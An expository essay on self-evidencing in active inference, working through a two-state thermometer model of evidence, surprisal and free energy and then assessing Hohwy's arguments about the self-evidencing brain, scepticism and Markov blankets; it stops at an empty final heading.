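# Self-evidencing: how an agent's internal dynamics maximise evidence for its own generative model

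## Model evidence, surprisal and free energy

Self-evidencing is the idea that an agent perceives and acts so that what it senses is evidence for its own model of the world and of itself. For example, a person stays alive only while their core temperature stays near 37°C, so a reading close to that is evidence that they still exist as the kind of thing they are, while a reading of −5°C is evidence that they do not. Parr, Rikhye and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Prefrontal Computation as Active Inference* and conclude that people should seek out evidence of their own existence to stay alive. A cold person who shivers, puts on a coat or moves into the sun brings their temperature closer to 37°C, and so gets stronger evidence.

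Self-evidencing belongs to a family of theories in neuroscience and philosophy that treat perception as probabilistic inference. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, supplied most of the mathematics. In *The self-evidencing agent*, the philosopher Jakob Hohwy defines self-evidencing in technical terms as maximising model evidence by minimising free energy. Both quantities come from statistics and can be defined exactly using a model with only two hidden states.

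### A thermometer and a two-state model

Suppose a body is either warm or cold, and a fallible sensor reads either warm or cold. The sensor reads warm with probability 0.9 if the body is warm and 0.2 if the body is cold. Before any reading, the agent assigns probability 0.9 to the body being warm. These three numbers determine a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution p(η, s) over sensory data s and their hidden causes η. Here s is the reading and η is the state of the body, which is hidden because the agent can observe it only through the sensor.

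The model evidence for a reading is the probability that the model gives to it once the hidden causes are averaged out (statisticians also call it the marginal likelihood):

p(s) = Σ p(η, s), summing over η

A warm reading can come from a warm body (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or a cold one (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), so its evidence is 0.83. A cold reading has evidence 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17.

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability, a name that *Novelty or Surprise?* credits to Tribus. With natural logarithms, the warm reading has a surprisal of 0.19 and the cold reading 1.77. Because the negative logarithm falls as probability rises, lowering surprisal is the same as raising evidence. *Multiscale integration* explains that surprisal measures how uncharacteristic a sensory state is and has nothing to do with feeling surprised. A winter swimmer may not be surprised to be cold, but the cold reading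 still has a surprisal of 1.77 under this model.

Calling a probability "evidence" makes most sense when there is a rival model to compare. A second model might have the same sensor but a body that has lost control of its heat and is warm with probability only 0.1. Under that model, the evidence from a warm reading is 0.27. A warm reading favours the first model by about three to one, and a cold reading favours the second by more than four to one. Parr and colleagues compare two readings under a single model and leave the rival unstated, but the phrase "evidence for the person's continued existence" needs some such comparison to have its ordinary meaning.

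### Why free energy bounds surprisal

A new reading also calls for a new belief about its cause. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability of each cause once the reading is in:

p(η | s) = p(η, s) / p(s)

After a cold reading, the posterior probability of a warm body is 0.09 / 0.17, or 0.53. One cold reading from a fallible sensor moves the agent from near confidence that the body is warm to about even odds.

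The division is easy here because p(s) has only two terms, but realistic models have far too many to sum. *An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise* gives the example of a taster who notices a citrusy aroma. To compute its exact probability, the taster would have to sum over every combination of grape, region, winemaking technique and chemistry. An agent without the time for this must approximate the posterior with a variational density, q(η), and needs a way to score it that does not require p(s).

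The score builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

D[q ‖ p] = Σ q(η) ln [q(η) / p(η)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The proof takes one line. Since ln x is never more than x − 1, the negative of the divergence, Σ q ln (p/q), is never more than Σ q (p/q − 1). That sum equals Σ p − Σ q when q gives some probability to every cause, and is then zero because both distributions sum to one. (If q rules some causes out, the sum can only be smaller.)

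Variational free energy, F, compares the agent's belief with the joint distribution:

F = Σ q(η) ln [q(η) / p(η, s)]

Everything on the right is available to the agent, since it involves only the belief and the generative model. Now replace p(η, s) with the equal quantity p(η | s) p(s). The logarithm splits in two, and because q sums to one, the part containing p(s) comes out of the sum:

F = D[q(η) ‖ p(η | s)] − ln p(s)

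Free energy is thus divergence plus surprisal. The divergence cannot be negative, so F is never less than the surprisal, and equals it only when q is the exact posterior. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, derives the same bound from a general rule for splitting divergences. Parr and colleagues derive it from Jensen's inequality, which for a logarithm means that the average of the logs is at most the log of the average.

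Suppose the agent ignores the cold reading and keeps its prior of 0.9. Then F = 0.9 ln (0.9/0.09) + 0.1 ln (0.1/0.08) = 2.09. This calculation does not use the model evidence, 0.17. The surprisal accounts for 1.77 of F, and the remaining 0.32 is the divergence between the agent's belief and the posterior. If the agent updates to the posterior, the divergence becomes zero and F falls to 1.77, the lowest value any belief can give for this reading and model.

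Jumping to the conclusion that the body is certainly cold would be worse than ignoring the reading, with an F of about 2.5. A second way of splitting free energy explains why:

F = D[q(η) ‖ p(η)] + Σ q(η) [−ln p(s | η)]

The first term, complexity, measures how far a belief moves from the prior. The second, inaccuracy, measures how badly the belief explains the reading, and is usually written as negative accuracy. Keeping the prior gives zero complexity and an inaccuracy of 2.09. Certainty of cold gives a complexity of 2.3 and an inaccuracy of 0.2. The posterior has a complexity of 0.45 and an inaccuracy of 1.32, and their total of 1.77 is the smallest for any belief.

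### What perception cannot change

Perception tightens the bound, but only action or learning raises the evidence. An agent that revises its beliefs after a cold reading can remove the 0.32 of avoidable free energy, but it cannot get below the surprisal of 1.77, which does not depend on q. To do better, it must get a different reading or have a different model. Much of the later argument about self-evidencing depends on this distinction, because "minimising free energy" covers both tightening the bound and raising the evidence, and only raising the evidence makes the agent's sensations more probable under its model.

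| Reading | Belief that the body is warm | Divergence | Surprisal | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.90 (prior kept) | 0.32 | 1.77 | 2.09 |
| Cold | 0.53 (posterior) | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Warm | 0.90 (prior kept) | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Warm | 0.98 (posterior) | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) draw nearly the same distinction in *The Markov blankets of life*. They write that changing an agent's internal states, which they call a form of perception, can reduce only the divergence, and that changing its active states, which they call a form of action, can change only the surprisal. The first claim is right, but the second is a little too strong. Action, unlike perception, can change the surprisal, but it can also change the divergence. The table shows that if the agent holds its belief at 0.9 and warms itself until the sensor gives a warm reading, surprisal falls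 by 1.59 and the divergence falls by 0.25, because a new reading brings a new posterior.

*Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) lists three ways for an organism to lower its free energy: changing its beliefs, changing the parameters of its model (learning), and changing the world. Suppose that after many cold readings the agent learns to lower its prior for a warm body from 0.9 to 0.5. The evidence for a cold reading rises from 0.17 to 0.45, and its surprisal falls to 0.80. But the probabilities of the two readings must sum to one, so the surprisal of a warm reading rises from 0.19 to 0.60. Learning moves evidence from some sensations to others, so whether the agent gains depends on which sensations it later encounters.

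*A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) instead treats surprisal as constant in learning as well as in perception, so that it changes only when an agent acts to select new observations. The difference is mostly in whether the model's parameters count as fixed. The paper's equations treat them as unknowns that the agent infers, so the evidence already averages over every value they might take, and learning becomes a slow kind of perception. In the thermometer example, the 0.9 is a fixed part of the model, so changing it changes the evidence. Even when the parameters are treated as unknowns, an agent that has learned from past readings gives a different probability to the next one. If the model has the wrong structure, the paper calls for model selection or structure learning, in which the agent picks or builds a different model, and this changes the evidence whichever way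 the parameters are treated.

### Markov blankets, the free energy principle and active inference

The theory uses a Markov blanket to separate an agent from its surroundings. The blanket consists of the sensory and active states that make internal and external states conditionally independent. If you knew the blanket states, observing the external states would tell you nothing more about the internal ones, or vice versa. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, write external, sensory, active and internal states as η, s, a and μ, and group active and internal states together as autonomous states, α. (Kenny and others who work with discrete models write s for the hidden state and o for the observation, which can make the papers hard to compare.) In the simplest arrangement, internal states do not directly influence sensory or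 external states, and external states do not directly influence active or internal ones. For a single cell, the internal states lie within the cell, the sensory states are those of its surface, and the active states include the actin filaments underneath that move it. In the temperature example, the brain's activity is internal and encodes q, the thermoreceptors are sensory, and the muscles that shiver are active. Body temperature is external because, relative to the brain, the rest of the body is part of the world.

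The free energy principle is the claim that things which persist apart from their surroundings can be described as minimising free energy. Friston first proposed it in the mid-2000s as a theory of the brain, and he and others later widened it to cover anything with a Markov blanket. Ramstead (2024), in *The Free Energy Principle*, says that anything that exists in this sense will look to an outside observer as if it minimises surprisal, or the free energy that bounds it. Friston and colleagues reverse the familiar biological question of what things must do in order to exist, and ask what things must do if they exist. They compare the principle to that of least action in physics, which by itself no experiment could refute, and say that experiments can test only the generative model a researcher proposes for a particular system. They also define q as the posterior, so the divergence is zero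 and free energy equals surprisal. The gap that perception closed in the thermometer example appears only when q is an approximation.

The word "energy" misleads many readers. Kenny complains that Friston's early papers often confused variational free energy (F) with thermodynamic free energy, the energy available to do physical work. Friston and colleagues now distinguish the two. The entropy term in F measures the uncertainty of a belief about external states. Minimising F raises that entropy but usually lowers the entropy of the internal states.

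Active inference explains perception and action as jointly minimising free energy. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways an agent can do this. It can change its beliefs to fit its sensory data, or act to change the data so that they fit its model. On this account, a movement begins when the brain predicts the sensations that the movement would bring, and reflexes make the prediction come true. The prior of 0.9 for a warm body therefore represents both what the agent takes to be likely and what it is trying to bring about, since Parr and colleagues, in their 2019 paper, treat the most probable observations as the preferred ones. Treating them this way lets the theory do without a separate notion of reward, but it is also a natural reason to doubt the theory, because people often expect things that they do not want.

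Active inference and the free energy principle are usually presented together, but Kenny argues that they can be separated. An engineer can use standard machine learning methods to build an agent that predicts its future sensations and acts to fulfil those predictions, without making any claim about what it takes for a thing to exist. With or without the principle, planning needs more than F, which scores beliefs against a reading the agent already has. An agent deciding whether to light a fire has no such reading yet. Most work on active inference scores the options by an expected free energy, while *Generalised free energy and active inference* uses a generalised free energy that treats future observations as hidden states, which the agent must infer along with the others.

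## From Hempel's self-evidencing explanations to Hohwy's self-evidencing brain

The term "self-evidencing" comes from the philosophy of science, where it described explanations. Carl Hempel (1965) introduced it in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* while defending his view that an explanation is a kind of argument. The premises state general laws and particular conditions, which together logically imply the conclusion that a certain event occurred. Anyone who had known the premises in time could therefore have predicted the event.

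The philosopher Michael Scriven objected that some good explanations could not have served as predictions. Suppose a man kills his unfaithful wife and we explain the killing by his intense jealousy. People may have known beforehand that he was jealous, but only the killing shows that he was jealous enough to kill. Hempel replied that we sometimes learn a premise only after the event, and that we could have predicted the event if we had known the premise earlier. But he thought Scriven had noticed something of interest, and he called an explanation self-evidencing if the occurrence of the event it explains is the only evidence, or an indispensable part of the only evidence, for at least one of its premises.

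One of Hempel's examples is the pattern of dark lines in a star's spectrum. An astronomer explains the lines by saying that the star's atmosphere contains elements, such as hydrogen and calcium, that absorb light at those wavelengths. The lines may be the only evidence that the elements are there. The astronomer can test the optical theory and the spectroscope separately, so the presence of the elements is the only premise that depends on the lines. The lines support that premise only in combination with the theory.

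Whether an explanation is self-evidencing depends on what other evidence people have when they give it. Strong ultraviolet light causes skin cancer in some people and not in others, so Hempel suggests that a full explanation of one patient's cancer would cite both the exposure and an unusual sensitivity to radiation. If the cancer is the only sign of the sensitivity, the explanation is self-evidencing. It would no longer be self-evidencing if someone invented a separate test for sensitivity. Hempel also warns that a self-evidencing explanation may rest on a poorly supported premise, but it need not. For example, if background theory rules out any other source for the dark lines in a spectrum, the lines are very strong evidence for the elements that explain them.

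### The footprint in the snow

Hohwy, in *The self-evidencing brain* (2016), illustrates the idea with an example adapted from the philosopher Peter Lipton. You look out of the window, see a footprint in the snow and conclude that a burglar has been around. The burglar explains the footprint, and the footprint is your reason for believing there was a burglar. Hohwy calls this an explanatory-evidentiary circle. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, calls such circularity benign and gives an example from astronomy, in which a star's speed of recession explains the red-shift of its light and the red-shift is the reason for believing the star is receding at that speed.

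The circle is benign because explaining and supporting are different relations. The burglar explains the footprint by having caused it, while the footprint supports the burglar only by making a burglar more probable. Suppose the probability of a burglar on any one night is 0.01, a burglar would leave a footprint with probability 0.8, and a footprint would appear without a burglar with probability 0.002. By Bayes' rule, seeing the footprint raises the probability of a burglar from 0.01 to 0.80. It would be a mistake to then reason that, because a burglar is now likely and would leave a footprint, the footprint supports the burglar further. This would count the footprint twice and push the probability above 0.999 with no new evidence. Hempel himself defended the circle by arguing that anyone who asks why an event happened already accepts that it did, so the explanation does not have to prove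 it.

The circle becomes vicious if someone questions the evidence. Suppose fresh snow covers the footprint and a neighbour doubts that you ever saw one. You cannot reply that there must have been a footprint because there was a burglar, since the footprint was your only reason for believing there was a burglar. Hempel has this kind of circularity in mind.

In Hohwy's example, someone instead suggests that hoaxers made the footprint to trick you into believing in burglars. He presents this as a doubt about whether the evidence occurred, but a hoaxer's footprint is still a footprint, so the hoax is a rival explanation. Your belief in the burglar doesn't count against it either. Suppose that hoaxers have a prior probability of 0.005 and would leave a footprint as reliably as a burglar. Given the footprint, the probability of a burglar is then 0.57 instead of 0.80, and the probability of a hoax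 is 0.29. The burglar is twice as likely as the hoax both before and after you see the footprint. You cannot cite the figure of 0.80 against the hoax, because the calculation that produced it left hoaxers out. You need independent evidence, such as a forced lock. Hohwy concludes that the circle creates an evidentiary boundary between a model with its evidence and the hidden causes that must be inferred. He uses this boundary to argue for scepticism and for a mind confined to the skull.

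### From explanations to agents

Friston had already connected model evidence with existence in 2010. In a passage that Hohwy quotes, he wrote that keeping surprise (surprisal) as low as possible amounts to gathering as much "sensory evidence for an agent's existence" as possible, provided that the agent counts as a model of the world it lives in. Without that condition, the statement would be about evidence for a model and would not imply that any agent exists.

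Hohwy's argument for the self-evidencing brain can be set out in five steps:

1. The brain does nothing but minimise prediction error, the difference between the sensory input it predicts and the input it receives.
2. Minimising prediction error is inference to the best explanation.
3. When a model explains its input, the input becomes evidence for the model.
4. The agent is that model.
5. Therefore the agent's sensory input is evidence for the agent's existence.

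The argument changes what "self-evidencing" means. Hempel calls an explanation self-evidencing because other evidence for it is missing, whereas Hohwy treats self-evidencing as something a brain can get better at, gaining more evidence for its model as it does. Hempel's sense still applies to the brain if we consider all of its input together. You can check a footprint by touching it, but any check on the senses as a whole would have to come through the senses, so the brain's model as a whole never has independent support.

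### Does the brain only minimise prediction error?

Hohwy assumes the first step without arguing for it, though he cites reviews of computational, brain-imaging and psychophysical studies in its favour. The word "only" makes the assumption stronger than the third step requires, since the brain's input could still support its model if the brain did more than minimise prediction error. But "only" matters for the fourth step, because an agent whose brain does other things may be more than a model.

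Some supporters of the free energy principle derive the first step from the fact that organisms survive. *Is the brain an organ for free energy minimisation?* (Williams, 2021) sets out their reasoning. Living things must stay within the states that allow them to survive, so an observer will rarely find them outside those states. Survival therefore means avoiding improbable states, or keeping surprisal low, where the probability of a state reflects how often observers find the organism in it. Organisms cannot calculate surprisal directly, so they minimise free energy instead.

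Williams argues that this reasoning conflates two meanings of the principle. On the first, any surviving organism can be described as keeping its surprisal low, which implies nothing about how its brain works. On the second, organisms survive because their brains minimise free energy. This would be informative about brains, but it doesn't follow from the fact that organisms exist. If Williams is right, Hohwy's first step has to rest on neuroscience. Hohwy appealed to neuroscience in 2016, but in his 2026 book he argues for self-evidencing a priori and leaves the empirical evidence to theories of particular brains and bodies.

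### Prediction without explanation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) defines inference to the best explanation as the use of explanatory reasoning to justify hypotheses. A detective reasons this way when inferring that Moriarty did it because his guilt would best explain the fingerprints. Hohwy thinks a brain minimising prediction error does the same, since it selects the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. He adds that the method favours features people look for in a good explanation, such as simplicity, which enters through the complexity term in free energy.

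Lipton would probably call this inference to the likeliest explanation. He contrasts it with inference to the "loveliest" explanation, the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. The claim that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormative power" is very likely to be correct, but explains almost nothing. Lipton prefers the loveliest version because it is nearly trivial to say that people infer the explanation they judge most likely. Hohwy can accept this, since he only needs the brain to favour hypotheses that are probable given its input. But then Bayes' rule is enough to account for which hypotheses the brain favours, and calling them explanations adds little.

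Predicting something is also different from explaining it, as one of Hempel's examples shows. Koplik spots are small whitish spots inside the cheeks that appear early in measles. A doctor who sees them can predict a fever, but the spots do not explain it. A brain that learned only such regularities could have little prediction error and still explain very little. A supporter of the theory can answer that the brain's generative model describes how hidden causes produce sensations, so it would include something like the measles virus.

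That answer is in tension with what Hohwy writes about catching a ball. A fielder can catch a ball by running so that it appears to move in a straight line, without calculating its path through the air. Hohwy accepts any model that minimises prediction error on average and over the long run, but he also maintains that the fielder's shortcut works only because the brain already models many causes in the world. This may be true of fielders, but it does not follow from their success at prediction.

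### Evidence for which model, against which rival?

The third step conflates support for a hypothesis with support for a model. Hohwy separates them in a note, saying that a model generates hypotheses and that inference shapes these to give evidence for the model. In the thermometer example, a cold reading supports the hypothesis that the body is cold, but it also favours the rival model, in which the body has lost control of its heat, by more than four to one. Even if the agent explains the reading as well as its model allows, by moving to the exact posterior, the reading still counts against the model.

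This is a problem for Hohwy's claim that a model maximises the evidence for itself as it explains away surprising input. Explaining input away is perception, which cannot raise the evidence, so the claim is true only of action and learning.

Only the ratio of the evidence for the agent's model to the evidence for a rival shows which model the data support, because the size of each depends on how finely we describe the data. Suppose the sensor also stamps every reading with a random number from 1 to 1,000. A warm reading with any particular stamp now has a probability of 0.00083 under the agent's model and 0.00027 under the rival. Both values are a thousand times lower than without the stamp, but the reading still favours the agent's model by about three to one.

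Philosophers of science have long worried about overlooked rival explanations. Lipton says that "inference to the best explanation" is shorthand for inferring the best of the available competing explanations, if it is good enough. *On inferring explanations and inference to the best explanation* (2023) points out that calling an explanation the best of all possible ones implies that it beats rivals nobody has thought of, and that it is unclear what could justify such a judgement. *Theories of Confirmation* (2021), a set of University of Pittsburgh course notes, warns that scientists often move from "better than this rival" to "best of all" without saying so. The notes also criticise the literature for relying too much on examples about human action, such as footprints in the snow, in which the rival plays only a small part.

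A brain does compare some alternatives, such as rival hypotheses about a footprint or, in learning, different settings of its model's parameters. These comparisons are enough to give model evidence a use inside the brain. But neither includes the alternative that Hohwy's conclusion seems to require, which is that the agent does not exist.

### A true model and an existing one

In statistics, evidence for a model is evidence that the model is right about how the data arise, not that the model exists. If a weather office's model gets the forecast badly wrong every day for a month, the forecasters have strong evidence against the model but no reason to doubt that it exists. This difference remains even if we say that the agent is the model, because a person with a bad model of the world still exists.

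Hohwy offers a link between the two. He says that the model or agent would not exist unless the sensory input it explains away had occurred. Suppose that this is so and that an agent's existence, A, guarantees input of a certain kind, s. Then p(s | A) is 1, and Bayes' rule gives:

p(A | s) = p(A) / p(s)

The input supports the agent's existence only to the extent that such input would be less probable without the agent. A core temperature near 37°C is strong evidence by this standard, because a dead body in a cold place would soon lose it. The footprint is not, because you would exist whether or not it was there. Having any sensation shows that someone exists to have it. But extreme cold shows this just as well as warmth does, so merely having a sensation cannot be the evidence that an agent gains by lowering its surprisal.

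Hohwy could reply that he means the existence of this particular agent. He writes that sensory input determines the model's parameters and so "the shape of the agent". If your predictions about burglars and snow kept failing, you would have to revise your model, and the agent with the old model would be gone. On this reading, every successful prediction helps to keep an agent in existence, but the agent stops existing and another replaces it whenever it learns something, which is not what people normally mean by survival. Elsewhere Hohwy ties surprisal to the states that a creature tends to occupy over the long run, which define the kind of creature it is. An agent can then survive learning, but a single footprint has almost no bearing on whether the agent exists.

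Identifying agents with models also affects how many agents there are. Hohwy uses this against philosophers who think that a person's notebook can be part of their mind. If a person and a notebook together formed a second explanatory-evidentiary circle, he argues, their input would be evidence for a second agent overlapping the first, which he considers a problem for his opponents' view. But he gets the second agent only by treating evidence for a model as evidence for an agent, and someone who rejects that step can accept the second circle without accepting a second agent.

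The conclusion therefore holds for a narrower range of input than Hohwy claims. Temperature, blood sugar and other signs of a working body are evidence that the agent is alive, because without them the body would be failing or dead. Most of what people see and hear is evidence about the world, and bears on their survival only indirectly. In the 2026 book, Hohwy defines self-evidencing as a model existing because it is used to explain observations. This definition includes the link with existence, so the question becomes which models meet it.

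### Walking to the window

Hohwy anticipates the worry that a self-evidencing brain may seem passive, only waiting for surprising input and then explaining it. He changes the burglar story to answer it. This time he already suspects a burglar, so he walks to the window and looks for a footprint. The footprint he finds is still an indispensable part of the support for his hypothesis. In his view, the better a brain is at seeking out evidence that it can explain, the more evidence it gets for its own existence.

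Hohwy describes active inference as sampling the world for "evidence that would support one's hypotheses", but looking out of the window may produce evidence against them. Suppose that noises in the night have already raised the probability of a burglar to 0.8, and that the earlier numbers for footprints still apply. There is a 0.64 probability of finding a footprint, which would make the burglar almost certain, and a 0.36 probability of finding none, which would lower the probability of a burglar to 0.44. The average of the two resulting probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, is exactly 0.8. For any agent that follows Bayes' rule, this average equals the probability before the observation. On average, then, looking reduces uncertainty but cannot make a favoured hypothesis more probable.

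Hohwy also has to explain why the walk happens. Before a movement starts, the brain's prediction of how it will feel is false, and the brain could remove the error by accepting that the body is still. Drawing on work by Friston and others, Hohwy answers that the brain expects its current input to become less reliable the longer the body stays still. It therefore gives less weight to signals that the body is at rest, so the prediction of movement persists and the reflexes make it true.

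This implies that people should sense their bodies less strongly whenever they move, and Hohwy cites the fact that people cannot easily tickle themselves. He and his colleagues found that this was true even when people had the illusion of having swapped bodies with someone else. The finding fits his account, but it would also be expected if the brain only subtracted the touch it expected from its own hand. More distinctively, Hohwy's account predicts that movement weakens sensation in general, including sensations that the movement did not cause.

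Some actions change what there is to observe. If you go outside and press your own boot into the snow, you will certainly see a footprint, but it won't be evidence of a burglar, because it would be there whether or not a burglar had come. Shivering, by contrast, warms the body, so the sensor's warm reading is correct. But a person could also get a warm reading by holding a hot-water bottle against the sensor while the rest of the body stayed cold. The evidence for the model, p(s), is 0.83 in both cases, because it depends only on the reading, not on how the agent got it.

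## Whether self-evidencing cuts the mind off from the world

Hohwy thinks a brain has an evidentiary boundary like the one in the burglar story. Its evidence is the activity at its sensory surfaces. It must infer everything beyond them, and it has no independent way to check its input as a whole.

Hohwy concludes from this that the mind is "inferentially secluded", that nobody can refute scepticism about the external world from the inside, and that the mind is in the brain. The first two conclusions depend on what the boundary does, but the third needs a further premise to establish where the boundary is.

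### What no input can rule out

Suppose Descartes' evil demon feeds you exactly the sensations that an ordinary world would. Every input is as probable with the demon as without it, so by Bayes' rule no input can change the odds. If you start by giving the demon a probability of one in a million, that probability will be the same after a lifetime of experience. The odds between the burglar and the hoaxer stayed at two to one for the same reason.

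A demon is easier to detect if it sets each thermometer reading in the two-state model at random. If the body's state does not change, ten warm readings in a row have a probability of 0.31 under the agent's model and about 0.001 under this demon, so they favour the agent's model by about 320 to one. To avoid being detected this way, a demon would have to copy the statistics of the ordinary world.

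Hohwy says that the Bayesian framework entails scepticism, so anyone who rejects scepticism must reject the framework too. In *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* (2017) he goes further, writing that no perceptual belief is ever justified, because the evidence for it cannot exclude its being false. This is too strong, because Bayesian reasoning handles evidence that leaves alternatives open. A footprint that raises the probability of a burglar from 0.01 to 0.57, with hoaxers included in the calculation, is a good reason to check the doors. Hohwy's conclusion needs the extra premise that a belief is justified only if the evidence rules out every alternative. Without that premise, it follows only that your confidence in an ordinary world rests on a prior that no input can test.

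Some philosophers who emphasise the body and action regard scepticism as a sign that a theory of mind has gone wrong. If the mind includes parts of the body and the world, the sceptic has no boundary between mind and world to exploit. Hohwy would rather keep the boundary and accept the scepticism. He adds in *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* that a theory with no clear line between a belief and what it is about may rule out beliefs altogether, and therefore knowledge.

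### Contact through inference

A secluded brain still receives information from the world through prediction error, and it could not reduce that error if its hypotheses had no connection with the world. The philosopher Andy Clark, who also sees the brain as an organ for prediction, thinks this connection is enough for real contact. In a passage that Hohwy quotes, Clark insists that people perceive the world itself and not a hypothesis about it. On his view, inference gives creatures access to the world, so it cannot also cut them off from it. Clark's *Busting out* (2017) adds that this knowing contact consists partly in the body and its actions.

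Hohwy replies that having measurements of rainfall and their average is very different from having the rain. He also denies that faster processing or more levels of processing would bring the mind closer to the world, since a crude system with a poor model is secluded in the same sense as a human brain. He is right about the evidence, but this doesn't settle what people perceive. Someone on the phone hears a friend only through an electrical signal, and couldn't tell the friend from a perfect impersonator by listening. But if the friend is on the line, the listener is talking to the friend, not the signal. Clark can therefore accept that the senses have no independent check and still hold that people perceive the world.

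According to *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon*, Clark thinks scepticism is a distraction because embodied theories would probably face it too. He is more interested in whether the brain has to build a detailed inner copy of its surroundings before it can act. Hohwy agrees that this is a separate question. He defines internalism as the view that all perception and cognition happen inside a Markov blanket, which makes Clark an internalist as well. He defers the question of how rich the inner model is.

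### The crooked scientist and the two clocks

Hohwy compares the brain to a scientist testing hypotheses. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016), in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, argue that this gets the brain's task wrong. A person with a temperature of 39.8°C who merely came to expect that temperature would not live for long. Someone falling downstairs may have excellent evidence that they are about to break their neck, but their brain has to treat the fall as improbable and act to restore their balance. Bruineberg and colleagues call such a brain a "crooked and fraudulent scientist" because it assumes in advance that its owner will stay alive and manipulates the experiment until the result agrees. Its main task is to decide what to do, and an accurate picture of the world is useful to it only if it helps with that decision.

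This is a good objection to the idea that brains aim at accuracy for its own sake. It is weaker against the claim of seclusion, because a dishonest scientist depends on data as much as an honest one. The brain has to detect the fall before it can correct it, and it can detect it only through the senses.

Their other, more damaging argument starts from Christiaan Huygens's seventeenth-century observation that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam gradually fall into step, because each clock moves the beam slightly. Once you know how the beam moves, you can learn nothing more about one clock from the other, so the beam is a Markov blanket. You could describe each clock as inferring the hidden state of the other, but this would add nothing to the physics of the clocks and the beam. The arrangement is also symmetrical, so the description gives no special role to whichever clock we call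 internal. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that the boundary between an organism and its environment is real but does not hide the environment.

The clocks show that a Markov blanket alone does not produce seclusion. To be cut off in Hohwy's sense, a thing must have hypotheses that could be wrong, and a clock has none. Hohwy can reply that brains do have such hypotheses, but then seclusion depends on both the blanket and the claim that brains really make inferences.

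### What the demon has to do

*How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* uses the same clocks to ask whether action gives the agent any defence against the demon. Action helps with some questions, such as whether two observations have a common cause. Hans Reichenbach imagined an observer shut inside a cube with translucent walls. Five birds outside cast shadows on one wall, and mirrors throw a second set onto another. If the observer could frighten one bird and saw two shadows move, this would be evidence that they had a common cause. But a demon operating the shadows would also be a common cause, so the observer could not use this experiment to distinguish the demon from the birds.

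Hohwy then considers what the demon would have to do when the agent predicts the feeling of a raised arm. In an ordinary world, reflexes raise the arm and the prediction comes true. In the demon's world there may be no arm, so the demon must register the agent's output and supply the right feeling. It cannot prepare everything in advance, because the agent is noisy, has its own history of learning and sometimes explores without warning. If the demon fails to keep up, the agent's prediction error grows. At first the agent revises its model, but according to the free energy principle it eventually perishes. A demon that wants to keep the agent alive must therefore respond to the agent's actions just as the agent responds to the demon's signals, so the two become coupled oscillators, like the clocks.

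Hohwy concludes that the agent has some knowledge even in the demon's world. If it keeps prediction error low by acting, something outside must have roughly the causal and statistical structure that its model describes. For example, something must tend to go up when friends are near and be harder to lift when the agent is tired, whether it is an arm or part of the demon's machinery. A passive perceiver would have less assurance of this, because it would have to change its model to fit whatever input arrived.

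This weakens scepticism about the structure of the world but, as Hohwy accepts, doesn't change how likely the demon is relative to the ordinary world. The argument also excludes the demons that a sceptic would most want to use. Hohwy sets aside a demon that happens to guess correctly every time, and one that knows the laws of nature perfectly and can set the world's initial conditions. He also sets aside a world in which the agent's own outputs directly cause its sensations. Descartes gave his demon the utmost power, so a sceptic has no reason to consider only a demon that must learn from its victim.

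The same paper provides the basis for a stronger reply. Early on, Hohwy writes that the victim's internal states would all be misrepresentations. Later he suggests that these states get their content from their causal and statistical roles, so that "arm" refers to whatever plays the role of an arm. If so, "my arm is up" can be true in the demon's world too. The victim still wouldn't know what its arm is made of, or know about deeply hidden causes such as the demon's motives, but most of its everyday beliefs would be true. However, this reply depends on a theory of meaning that people can accept or reject whatever they think about self-evidencing.

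### Otto's notebook

Hohwy places the boundary at the edge of the nervous system. The mind begins at the receptors in the sense organs, muscles and gut. It ends mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain hands its predictions about movement to the reflexes. Heart rate and muscle tension are outside, and he considers them in principle as hidden as distant galaxies. (Such a boundary runs through the fingertips and the spine, so "skull-bound", which is his word for the mind, is only approximate.)

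Hohwy uses this boundary to reinterpret cases that other philosophers cite as evidence that the mind extends beyond it. He holds that the body matters to perception only because the brain models it as one more cause of sensory input. Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli argue that a brain in a vat would need something very like a body and an environment to keep it working. Hohwy agrees, but says this supporting machinery would only have to produce the right activity at the boundary. He similarly explains the fielder's shortcut for catching a ball as the product of an inner model.

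His most detailed case is Otto, a man with mild Alzheimer's disease whom Clark and David Chalmers invented in 1998. Otto looks up the address of a museum in his notebook, while Inga, who is healthy, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would count a process as part of thinking when it happened in the head, we should also count it when it happens outside. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind.

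Hohwy offers a different explanation of why the notebook seems special. To intend to go to the museum is to predict being there. Otto's brain compares possible courses of action by the sensations it expects from each, such as trees and joggers on a route through the park or cars and shoppers on the main road. The course of action that Otto trusts most involves reading the notebook, and he expects the input from its pages to be precise, so he weights it heavily. He relies on the notebook as Inga relies on her memory, but it remains an external object that he has beliefs about.

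Clark and Chalmers had already objected that such beliefs add needless complexity, since nobody thinks Inga consults a belief about her own memory before setting off. Hohwy answers that Otto's brain models the notebook as a cause of his sensations, whereas Inga's memory shapes what she expects to sense but is not one of the causes her brain models.

The difference is real, but it depends on treating Otto's eyes as the place where sensory input arrives. If we draw the boundary around Otto and the notebook together, the page is an internal state of that larger system, just as Inga's memory is internal to her. Hohwy's answer therefore shows only that the notebook is outside the boundary of Otto's brain, which Clark and Chalmers never denied.

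### Where the boundary lies

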